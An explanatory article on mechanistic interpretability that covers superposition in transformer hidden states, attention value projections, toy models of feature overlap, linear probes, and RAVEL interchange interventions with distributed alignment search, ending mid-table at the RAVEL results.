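# Superposition in transformer hidden states, and whether attention value projections can isolate feature subspaces

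## What do hidden states, features and attention heads mean here?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to the values in that list. The model then uses the final values to predict the next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what these numbers represent and how the network computes with them.

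Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. A head first multiplies a token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers, by a matrix called the value projection to get a much shorter list. Researchers want to know whether this step can pick out one attribute of a token, such as the country a city is in, and leave out the others.

### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

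The hidden state is the vector of d numbers that a transformer holds for one token at one layer. For Pythia 6.9B, an open research model from EleutherAI, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 32 layers, a hidden dimension of d = 4,096 and 32 attention heads per layer. Dividing the hidden dimension equally among the heads gives each a head dimension of r = 4,096 / 32 = 128.

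Processing starts with a lookup. Vocabularies now commonly run past 100,000 entries (*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives 128,256 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), and the model stores one vector of d numbers, the embedding, for each entry. The embedding is the first hidden state, h_0. Every layer then adds two more vectors to it. One comes from the layer's attention heads. The other comes from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that applies the same nonlinear transformation at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the hidden state after layer ℓ as a sum:

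h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer ℓ)

The residual stream is the running sum of the embedding and the outputs of each layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the final hidden state is the sum of 1,057 vectors: the embedding, 32 MLP outputs, and 1,024 attention head outputs (32 heads in each of 32 layers).

The idea of the residual stream as a shared channel comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The stream does no processing of its own. Layers read from it by multiplying it by a matrix and write to it by adding a vector, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no "privileged basis". Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged,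 so there is no reason to expect the 17th of the 4,096 numbers to mean anything by itself. If the hidden state has meaningful parts, they may lie along any direction in the space.

### One attention head, step by step

Given the prompt "People in Paris speak", with each word treated as one token, the model should continue with "French". A head at the last position, i, performs five steps.

1. It multiplies the hidden state at its own position by a matrix W_Q to get a query, q_i = W_Q h_i. It multiplies the hidden state at each position j, up to and including its own, by a matrix W_K to get keys, k_j = W_K h_j. Queries and keys have 128 numbers each.
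2. It scores each position by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head dimension (about 11.3). The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive weights A_ij that add up to 1. Scores of 3 for "Paris", 1 for "People", 1 for "speak" and 0 for "in" would give weights of about 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04.
3. It computes a value vector for each position, v_j = W_V h_j. The value projection W_V has 128 rows and 4,096 columns.
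4. It averages the value vectors with those weights: z_i = 0.76 v_Paris + 0.10 v_People + 0.10 v_speak + 0.04 v_in.
5. It multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, with 4,096 rows and 128 columns, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

The 32 heads of a layer do this in parallel. Code usually joins their 32 averages into one long vector and multiplies it by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals applying each head's own W_O to its average and adding up the results, so it makes sense to study one head at a time.

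In step 3, all the information about "Paris" that the last position receives through this head has to fit into 128 numbers, one thirty-second of the width of the hidden state. Elhage and colleagues note that the model can get around this limit only by using another head with the same attention pattern, which it sometimes does.

Models of this kind normalise the hidden state before each read. Most of that operation is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can fold into W_V and the other matrices. The rest multiplies the whole vector by a single number, which changes the length of a value vector but not its direction.

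The second simplification is the assumption that every head has its own value projection, which is no longer true of many newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so each group of four heads uses the same W_V. Most of the models in Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs that runs to November 2026, either share keys and values in this way or first compress them into a smaller common vector. Some, such as Tencent's Hy4, have four residual streams instead of one. With sharing or compression, the value is still essentially a linear function of the hidden state, so the algebra needs only small changes. Multiple streams need more care, and few experiments have studied them.

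### Why "where" and "what" come apart

Substituting the steps into one another shows that the four matrices of a head matter only in pairs. The score between positions i and j depends on W_Qᵀ W_K (the ᵀ means that rows and columns of W_Q change places), and the output is

head output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) h_j

Elhage and colleagues call the first product the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what the head copies from an attended token and where in the residual stream it writes that information. As a full matrix, the OV circuit of a Pythia head has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, nearly 17 million, but it is the product of two thin matrices that together hold only about a million.

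The argument for studying attention weights separately from value projections is a thought experiment. If we run the model once, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen, each head's output becomes a linear function of the hidden states. This is because constants have replaced the softmax, the only step in the head that isn't a matrix multiplication.

The split causes visible errors in small models. In one-layer transformers, Elhage and colleagues observed that a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what the head copies from "keep" is the same whichever later word attends to it.

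The division also holds when a model encodes word order by rotating queries and keys, as many do. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) places the rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K, inside the QK circuit.

The two circuits still interact in a running model, because the attention pattern sets how much each hidden state contributes to the average. A head that attends almost only to city names can separate attributes more easily than its value projection alone would suggest, because verbs and punctuation contribute little to its average.

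### Rank, subspace and kernel

Three terms from linear algebra describe what a matrix such as W_V keeps and what it loses. A small case shows all of them. Let the hidden state have three numbers (x, y, z), and let the value projection be the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The value vector is then

v = (x, y + z)

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, here 2. A subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The kernel is the subspace that the matrix sends to zero, here the line through (0, 1, −1), because y + z = 1 − 1 = 0. The vectors perpendicular to the kernel form the read subspace, here the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The dimensions of the kernel and the read subspace add up to d, which in this example is 1 + 2 = 3.

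Two hidden states that differ only by a vector in the kernel produce the same value. For example, the states (2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 3) both give (2, 4), so no later computation in the head can distinguish them.

A direction can also lie partly in each subspace. Suppose y measures how strongly a token stands for a country and z how strongly it stands for a spelling. Neither direction is in the kernel, so both affect v, but only their sum appears in v, and no later computation on v can recover either one. Features can therefore reach the value vector without being separable there. How far a real W_V can separate directions is a different mathematical question.

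For a Pythia head, W_V has rank at most 128, so its kernel (the subspace it maps to zero) has at least 3,968 of the 4,096 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that when a hidden state is perpendicular to every direction the weights read from, its product with the weights is zero, so the weights have no effect downstream for that input.

### Features as directions

Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in the model's activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects its expression. Most work uses a narrower version, in which a feature is a fixed direction φ in the space of hidden states, combined with a strength α that varies with the input. The hidden state is then approximately a weighted sum:

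h ≈ α_1 φ_1 + α_2 φ_2 + α_3 φ_3 + …

The number of terms may exceed d, an idea known as superposition, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular.

An attribute with many possible values, such as country, needs more than one direction. There might be one direction for France, another for Japan and so on. The span of these directions is the feature subspace for country.

Treating features as directions is a modelling assumption. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a study of how networks lose earlier learning, calls it a working assumption, and Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some features are. Their counterexamples to the strong form include the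 days of the week, which lie around a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which lie along a spiral in several models.

A circular feature still lies in a plane, which is a subspace, so a value projection can keep or discard it. However, the feature can't be described as a single direction with a single strength.

### "Paris", and three grades of isolation

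The running example is the hidden state for "Paris" at some middle layer. Suppose it carries the country (France), the language (French), the continent (Europe) and the spelling (it begins with a P). The first three attributes come from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for separating the attributes of entities that includes 3,552 cities. Spelling is a plausible addition because Lee and colleagues cite a feature for words beginning with "w" in a small Pythia model. The question is whether the value projection of one head can pass on the country and drop the rest. "Isolate" could mean three things here, and each needs its own evidence.

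An attribute is **readable** if some linear read-out of the head's values recovers it. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind can be tested only if it names the model, the location in it, the feature and the set of inputs. With the head's values as the location, their definition requires a matrix W and an offset b such that W v + b predicts the country from the value vector v with an average error below a stated tolerance. This grade requires only that the country be present, so a value vector that also held the language and the spelling would pass.

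A head is **selective** if its values suppress the other attributes, so that the same kind of read-out recovers them poorly. In the cleanest case, the directions of those attributes lie in the kernel of W_V.

Some attributes cannot be suppressed, even in principle, while the target remains. Huang and colleagues note that country entails continent, though not the reverse. If v has an independent direction for each country, a linear read-out can detect that a city is in Europe by adding the strengths of the directions for European countries. A fair test of selectivity therefore needs attributes that the target does not determine. Spelling is a better control than continent, because knowing that a city is in France gives almost no information about its first letter.

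A separation is **used by the model** if the model's behaviour depends on it. Lee and colleagues stress that read-outs cannot establish this, because they show that information has formed at some location, not that later computation uses it. For example, a head might separate the country signal perfectly but place almost no attention on "Paris", or write the signal along a direction that no later layer reads.

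Testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention. Huang and colleagues run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the candidate feature with the value it takes in "Tokyo is a large city". If the feature encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". Their Cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes as intended, and their Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The average of the two measures how well a method has disentangled the attribute. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, relies on such replacements because the model then receives only values that it would produce for some real input.

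The same test can be run on a single head by replacing the country part of v_Paris with that of v_Tokyo. If the answer changes, the model uses country information from this head. It may not depend on the head separating country from other attributes, though, since a later layer could extract the country from a value vector that encodes them all. Testing that dependence would also require adding the suppressed attributes back into the values and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

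## Why would a network store more features than it has dimensions?

If each attribute of "Paris" had a direction perpendicular to all the others, a value projection could keep the country and drop the spelling without error. But Pythia 6.9B's hidden states allow only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and its training text covers far more people, places, words and topics than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, so a read-out of one feature also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

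Sparsity could make that interference tolerable. Most features are absent from most inputs, and two features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

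### Distributed codes and compressed sensing

The idea of superposition has roots in neuroscience. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to only one person. It began as a joke, but experiments later found a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, though it also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. The alternative is a distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern across many neurons.

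Elhage and colleagues illustrate two meanings of "distributed" with sixteen items, four shapes in four colours. Four shape neurons and four colour neurons can represent each item as a combination of two independent features. A binary code needs only four neurons, because four on-off values give 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Like superposition, the binary code stores more items than it has neurons, but it has difficulty representing two items at once.

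Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies when one can recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements. If at most k of the n numbers are nonzero, about k log(n/k) suitable measurements are enough, up to a constant factor. For a million numbers with 50 nonzero, the formula gives about 500. The recovery procedure solves an optimisation problem for every input, but a network layer has only a matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, so Elhage and colleagues treat such results as limits on how much superposition is possible. They also note that if a fixed share of all features is active at a time, k grows with n, and the number of features that fit grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. That proportion is larger when features are sparser.

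### The toy model

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so Elhage and colleagues built a network whose features they knew. The input is a list f of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W with d rows and n columns compresses the list into a hidden vector, h = Wf, so column w_i is the direction of feature i. The same matrix, with rows and columns swapped, reads the features back:

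f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, and b is a list of learned offsets. Before the ReLU, the estimate of feature i is

|w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared errors, with the error on feature i multiplied by an importance I_i.

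Without the ReLU, the network is linear and gains nothing by storing more than d features. It keeps the d most important ones and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. The ReLU network does the same when features are usually active. In one experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before, it gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the other 15. As the features became sparser, the network began to store extra ones in directions that were not all perpendicular. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important followed as sparsity increased.

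Inputs with a single active feature explain the difference. If that feature's direction points partly away from another's, the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative offset can also remove small positive interference, but it shrinks the true signals. Interference remains a problem only when several features are active at once, which becomes rare as sparsity increases.

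### Two features in one dimension, by hand

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and its applications, work through the smallest case. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores them in a single number by pointing them in opposite directions: h = f_1 − f_2. The ReLU read-out estimates f_1 as ReLU(h) and f_2 as ReLU(−h). The best linear estimate of f_1 is p + h/2. With p = 0.05, the four possible inputs give:

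| f_1 | f_2 | Probability | h | ReLU estimate of f_1 | Best linear estimate of f_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU read-out fails only in the last row, where the features cancel. R² measures its accuracy as the share of a feature's variance that the estimate accounts for. The mean squared error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become sparser.

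The linear read-out has R² = 1/2 for every p. A correct read-out of f_1 must map −1 and 0 to 0 and map 1 to 1, which no straight line can do. The best line is wrong by nearly a half whenever exactly one feature is active. Greater sparsity makes these errors rarer but reduces the feature's variance at the same rate, so R² does not change.

Sharing the dimension also produces less error than giving it to one feature. A network that stores f_1 perfectly and always outputs zero for f_2 has a total expected error of p, or 0.05. The shared code with the ReLU has a total expected error of 2p², or 0.005.

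W_V is a linear map with no ReLU after it, so an attention head cannot filter out interference in its values the way this network does. Shi and colleagues warn that a feature may be present even when a linear read-out gives it a low score.

### Sharp transitions, pairs and polygons

To see when sharing starts, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and how often features were active from 100 per cent of the time down to 1 per cent. Each network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, which they call a "phase change". They calculated the loss for each arrangement and showed that the best arrangement changes abruptly where two losses cross.

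But the result depends on the details of the model. In comments included in the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind reports an exact solution for the version without offsets. It has another regime, at low sparsity, where two important features get nearly the same weight, so the network confuses them. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions. Both still reproduced the basic finding.

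With more dimensions the features form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

Here ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all the others has D_i = 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values clustered at fractions that matched particular shapes: 2/3 for triangles (three features in two dimensions), 3/4 for tetrahedra (four in three), 2/5 for pentagons (five in two) and 3/8 for square antiprisms (eight in three). Different shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with others in the same shape.

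The triangle's three directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active with strength t, the read-outs are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU recovers the input exactly by setting the negative values to zero. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors add up to zero, and no read-out of any kind can distinguish this input from an empty one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem with red, green and blue as the three directions, where a dark red and a medium salmon pink map to the same point. Allowing at most two of the three colours at once gives every permitted colour its own point but rules out salmon and white.

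Elhage and colleagues call this geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it is partly peculiar to their toy model. They think superposition itself is much more likely to occur in real networks.

### How much room there is in 4,096 dimensions

In two or three dimensions, storing more features than dimensions forces some feature directions to overlap heavily. The overlaps can be much smaller in a high-dimensional space, because two random directions there are almost always close to perpendicular. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the vectors within about one degree of perpendicular.

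No arrangement of many vectors can do much better than this on average. Take n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with n > d, and put all their dot products in an n-by-n table. The eigenvalues of this table, which measure how far it stretches space along its own axes, add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. It follows that the squares of all the entries add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal entries are all 1 and account for n of that total. Dividing the remainder among the n(n − 1) other entries gives a minimum for the average squared overlap, and the largest overlap μ cannot be below its square root:

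μ ≥ √[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))]

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap, ignoring sign, between any two vectors in a set of unit vectors in d dimensions. For three vectors in a plane it is 0.5, which is reached when they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. In 4,096 dimensions it is 0.011 for 8,192 vectors, 0.015 for 100,000 and 0.016 for a million, and it never exceeds 1/64 however many vectors there are. The largest overlap in a real collection can be well above this limit. A million random directions form about half a trillion pairs, and the largest overlap among them would be around 0.11. Even so, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of directions that fit within a fixed overlap tolerance grows exponentially with d.

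The tighter limit is on how many features can be active at once, because their small overlaps add up. With k other features active at strength 1 along random directions, the interference on any read-out is typically about √(k/d). For d = 4,096, that is 0.11 with 50 active features but 0.49 with 1,000, about half the size of a true signal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove matching results for the toy model's read-out when features are either on or off. If the n features have well-spread directions, the read-out identifies exactly which ones are on for nearly all inputs when on the order of d/log n or fewer are active, and for every input when on the order of √d or fewer are active. Ignoring constant factors, the limits for a million features in 4,096 dimensions would be about 300 active features in the first case and 64 in the second.

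### Features that occur together

These calculations treat features as independent, but the attributes of "Paris" are correlated. Text about France often concerns French as well. Elhage and colleagues tested sets of features that were always active together. The network stored them in perpendicular directions when it had enough room and close together when it had less. With less room still, it stored only their sum and discarded the difference between them. Features that were never active together tended to end up in opposite directions.

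Overlap between correlated features can even improve the read-out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real word statistics in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding common function words, and each of the 1.6 million training samples recorded which of these words occurred in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. In such data, "December" is evidence for "Christmas". If their directions overlap, interference from "December" raises the estimate of "Christmas" when "Christmas" is more likely to be present. For 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better from its context than from the word alone. When a typical Beatles context appeared without the word, the ReLU and a negative offset suppressed the false positive.

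Correlation also changes what a linear read-out can do. The twelve months lay around a circle in this network, because January occurs with February and December more often than with August. No two months were perpendicular, yet a decoder without a ReLU recovered them with an R² of 0.98. This is consistent with the two-feature example, because the strengths of strongly correlated features vary in fewer independent ways than there are features, so fewer dimensions are enough. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. With 800 dimensions and a threshold of R² = 0.5, only the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear read-out.

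The arrangement again depended on the number of dimensions, with related words forming clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800. Clear clusters returned at 800 when training included weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Weight decay favors clusters because storing n features in separate directions of length 1 takes a total squared weight of about n, while exploiting the correlations between features takes only about d.

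If language models behave the same way, the attributes that a head would most need to separate, such as country and language, may overlap much more than random directions do. That overlap might also help the model, in which case removing it would hurt its performance. Prieto and colleagues say that their setting does not capture the full richness of a language model's representations.

The months example also makes it harder to interpret the circles that Lee and colleagues cite as counterexamples to the idea that each feature has one direction. A circle of weekdays could be seven correlated features in a small space, or it could be an angle that the model computes with. Prieto and colleagues found the second kind in a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The circles appeared even though the number pairs in that task were uncorrelated. Keeping only the directions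 that carried the circles left accuracy at 94 per cent, and removing those directions cut it to 3 per cent. A circle alone therefore doesn't show whether superposition produced it.

### Features that the network leaves out

A network in superposition may still drop many features. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the width. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with lengths near zero, even though all the features had identical statistics. As the width grew, more features joined the first group, until every feature had a direction. Represented features outnumbered dimensions throughout, so the networks were in superposition both before and after that point.

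The width at which the last features gain a direction grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. For this experiment the formula gives about 265, up to a constant factor. It has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound, and Guo and colleagues derive it by comparing the loss from omitting a feature with the loss from the interference it would add. Omitting a feature adds the same loss at any width, while interference declines as the width grows. In the narrow phase the loss therefore depends little on width and rises in proportion to E. In the wide phase it falls in inverse proportion to the width and rises roughly with the square of E.

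When some features are more frequent than others, as in language, the network represents the frequent ones first and needs more width to represent them all. A read-out might therefore fail to find a rare attribute in a head's values because the model never stored it.

### Why mixed neurons prove little

Researchers arrived at the superposition hypothesis by observing polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Superposition produces such neurons, but they also have other causes.

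Neurons can respond to several features without superposition if the basis is rotated. For example, two features might lie along the axes of a two-neuron layer, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees puts them at about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but their dot product is still zero, so they don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original code. For this reason, Shi and colleagues adopt a definition from Prieto and colleagues that does not depend on neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of another feature in the set, and a single decoder can recover all of them to a stated accuracy. The distinction is especially important for the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so its individual coordinates should look mixed whether or not there is superposition.

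A neuron can also come to represent several features by chance during training, even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on such networks. Random starting weights can bring several features close to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there.

Even the labels people give to neurons are unreliable. The same survey cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked at the inputs that most strongly activated a unit. They found coherent-looking patterns for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

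### The evidence in language models

Some of the more direct evidence comes from experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), described by Shi and colleagues, on neurons in the early layers of Pythia models. Individual neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, summing the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from other combinations of its tokens, as we would expect if each feature were spread across neurons that also encode other features. However, the experiments did not test whether there were more features than neurons, and each neuron could still be responding to a conjunction of finer features.

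Token embeddings are an easier case to measure, since a model has tens of thousands of them and only a few thousand dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared the embeddings of dozens of open models and estimated how much incidental overlap each model tolerates as the mean similarity plus two standard deviations. The estimate was below 0.1 in one class, made up mostly of wider models, and above 0.2 in the other. Average similarities in the second class were typically between 0.1 and 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with nearly perpendicular directions. Nearly all the models in that class use the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them.

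Guha interprets the low-overlap class as consistent with active use of superposition, but random starting weights also produce nearly perpendicular embeddings, so training only had to keep them that way. Each embedding also represents exactly one token, which makes embeddings the easiest case for storing many items in shared dimensions. Deeper layers have to hold many features of a token at once, and Guha presents the extension from embeddings to those features as a hypothesis.

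A third line of evidence comes from how loss changes with model width. If a model gives every feature an overlapping direction, the toy model predicts that loss will fall in proportion to 1/width. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted open language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The fit used tokens as the features and covered only the final matrix that turns hidden states into predictions, not the middle layers. Other mechanisms could also produce a similar exponent.

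Researchers often cite sparse autoencoders as the main evidence for superposition, because these have extracted millions of interpretable directions from single layers. But the researcher chooses the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, so the number of directions it returns is not a count of the model's features. Barez and colleagues add that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. They conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

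The most direct confirmation would be a set of more than d distinct features that a single decoder can recover from one layer, with evidence that the model uses them. However, it is hard to decide which features count as distinct. A list containing "French", "city" and "French city" has three entries, but the third may add nothing to the first two.

The strongest evidence against the superposition hypothesis would be a set of at most d perpendicular directions that accounted for every feature a layer passes on and was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. The apparent mixing would then come only from looking along the wrong axes. Failing to find more than d features would be much weaker evidence, since the search method might have missed some. If superposition occurs, the model should also misread a feature more often when overlapping features are active, and less often in a wider model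 trained on the same data. If researchers could identify the features independently and found neither effect, interference would no longer help explain how the model works.

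## Does one token vector hold several attributes, stored linearly?

A model could keep the country, language and continent of "Paris" in separate parts of one hidden state whether or not its features outnumber its dimensions. The statement that it stores these attributes linearly combines four claims:

1. A linear read-out of the hidden state recovers the attribute.
2. The attribute occupies one direction or a small subspace.
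3. Changing the hidden state within that subspace changes the attribute and leaves the others alone.
4. The model relies on that subspace in its ordinary operation.

Shi and colleagues arrange claims about features in six levels, and evidence for one level does not automatically support the next. The lowest level requires only that some decoder does better than a guess, while the highest requires an account that correctly predicts the effects of new interventions. An accurate linear read-out reaches only the second level.

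### Word vectors

The idea that meaning lies along directions is older than the transformer. Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) gave every word a single vector, using only data on which words occur near each other. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives a vector close to that for "Rome". This works if the difference between the vectors for a capital and its country is roughly the same for both pairs.

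Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, trace the linear view of language models back to these results. They also list similar later findings in models that predict the next token, including directions for whether a statement is true and for a place's latitude and longitude. But a word vector is the same in every sentence, and no later layers compute with it, so the analogies can't show whether a transformer uses such directions.

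### What a linear probe shows

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts an attribute from a model's hidden states while the model's own weights stay fixed. To probe for country, a researcher runs the model on sentences about many cities, saves the hidden state at the last token of each city's name, and labels it with the correct country. The probe then computes a score for each country c:

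s_c = w_c · h + b_c

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts w_c and b_c to make the correct country more probable. A numerical attribute such as latitude needs only one score, fitted by least squares.

The test has to use cities that were not in the probe's training data. The training half of RAVEL, for example, has 1,776 cities, each with one vector of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels for them, including random ones.

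High accuracy on new cities shows that the information is present in linear form, but the result is only a correlation. Country predicts language well, so a probe for language may be reading the country. The information may also be a by-product of the network's structure. Shi and colleagues point out that even networks with random weights make many properties of their inputs linearly readable. They also describe experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on French-detecting neurons in Pythia models. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

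A probe vector for an attribute can also differ in direction from the attribute's representation vector, the direction in which the model writes it. Suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for country and (0.6, 0.8) for language. Reading country along (1, 0) also picks up 0.6 of the language signal. The probe vector (1, −0.75) avoids this, because its dot product is 1 with the country vector and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the language vector.

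### Changing one attribute of "Paris"

Probes don't change the model, so testing whether an attribute affects the model's answers requires an intervention. Huang and colleagues designed RAVEL for this purpose. Besides the cities, it contains 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, each with at least four attributes. The six city attributes are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The 150 prompt templates for cities include both ordinary sentences and JSON. Researchers can test a method on new entities with familiar templates, or on familiar entities with new templates. They generally keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly.

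Huang and colleagues replace part of one run's hidden state with the same part of another's, which they call an interchange intervention. The new part comes from a run on the source prompt, and the model answers the base prompt. Their Disentangle score is the average of Cause, which measures how often targeted answers change as intended, and Iso, which measures how often other answers stay the same.

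In this example, the source is "Tokyo is a large city" and the goal is to change only the country of "Paris". The table compares an ideal country swap with doing nothing and with replacing the whole hidden state. It assumes that replacing the whole state transfers everything about Tokyo.

| Base prompt | Ideal country swap | No intervention | Whole hidden state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the country of | Japan | France | Japan |
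| People in Paris speak | French | French | Japanese |
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| Cause | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Iso | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disentangle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both crude alternatives score 50 per cent, so that is the figure to compare results against, not zero.

The ideal column also places Paris in both Japan and Europe, which is contradictory. If a model computes the continent from the country when it answers, changing the country should change the continent too, and RAVEL counts that as a failure to isolate. A low Iso score can therefore mean either that two attributes share a subspace or that the model correctly infers one from the other.

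### Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention needs a subspace to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds one by training on the effects of the swap itself:

1. Choose k random perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the d-dimensional hidden space, and make them the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Run the model on the source and base prompts and record the hidden states h_source and h_base at the last token of the entity.
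3. Replace h_base with h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base). The matrix QQᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace.
4. Compare the model's answer with the intended one, such as "Japan", and adjust Q by gradient descent to make that answer more probable. The model's weights do not change.

The original version learned a full rotation of the space and swapped the first k coordinates of the rotated vector, which is equivalent.

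Step 3 can be illustrated with a three-dimensional hidden state and k = 1. Let the hidden state be (2, 1, 5) for "Paris" and (3, −6, 4) for "Tokyo", and let the learned direction be u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product with u is 2 for Paris and −3 for Tokyo, so the swap adds −5u to the Paris vector and gives (−1, −3, 5). This new vector has Tokyo's value of −3 along u and keeps Paris's values in every direction perpendicular to u. For example, the old and new vectors both have the value 1 along (0.8, −0.6, 0).

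Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, so the subspace it finds may also change other attributes. Huang and colleagues added a second loss term that penalises changed answers on prompts about those attributes, and they call this version multi-task DAS.

### Results on RAVEL

Huang and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and reported each method's score at its best layer:

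| What the intervention replaces | New entities | New templates |
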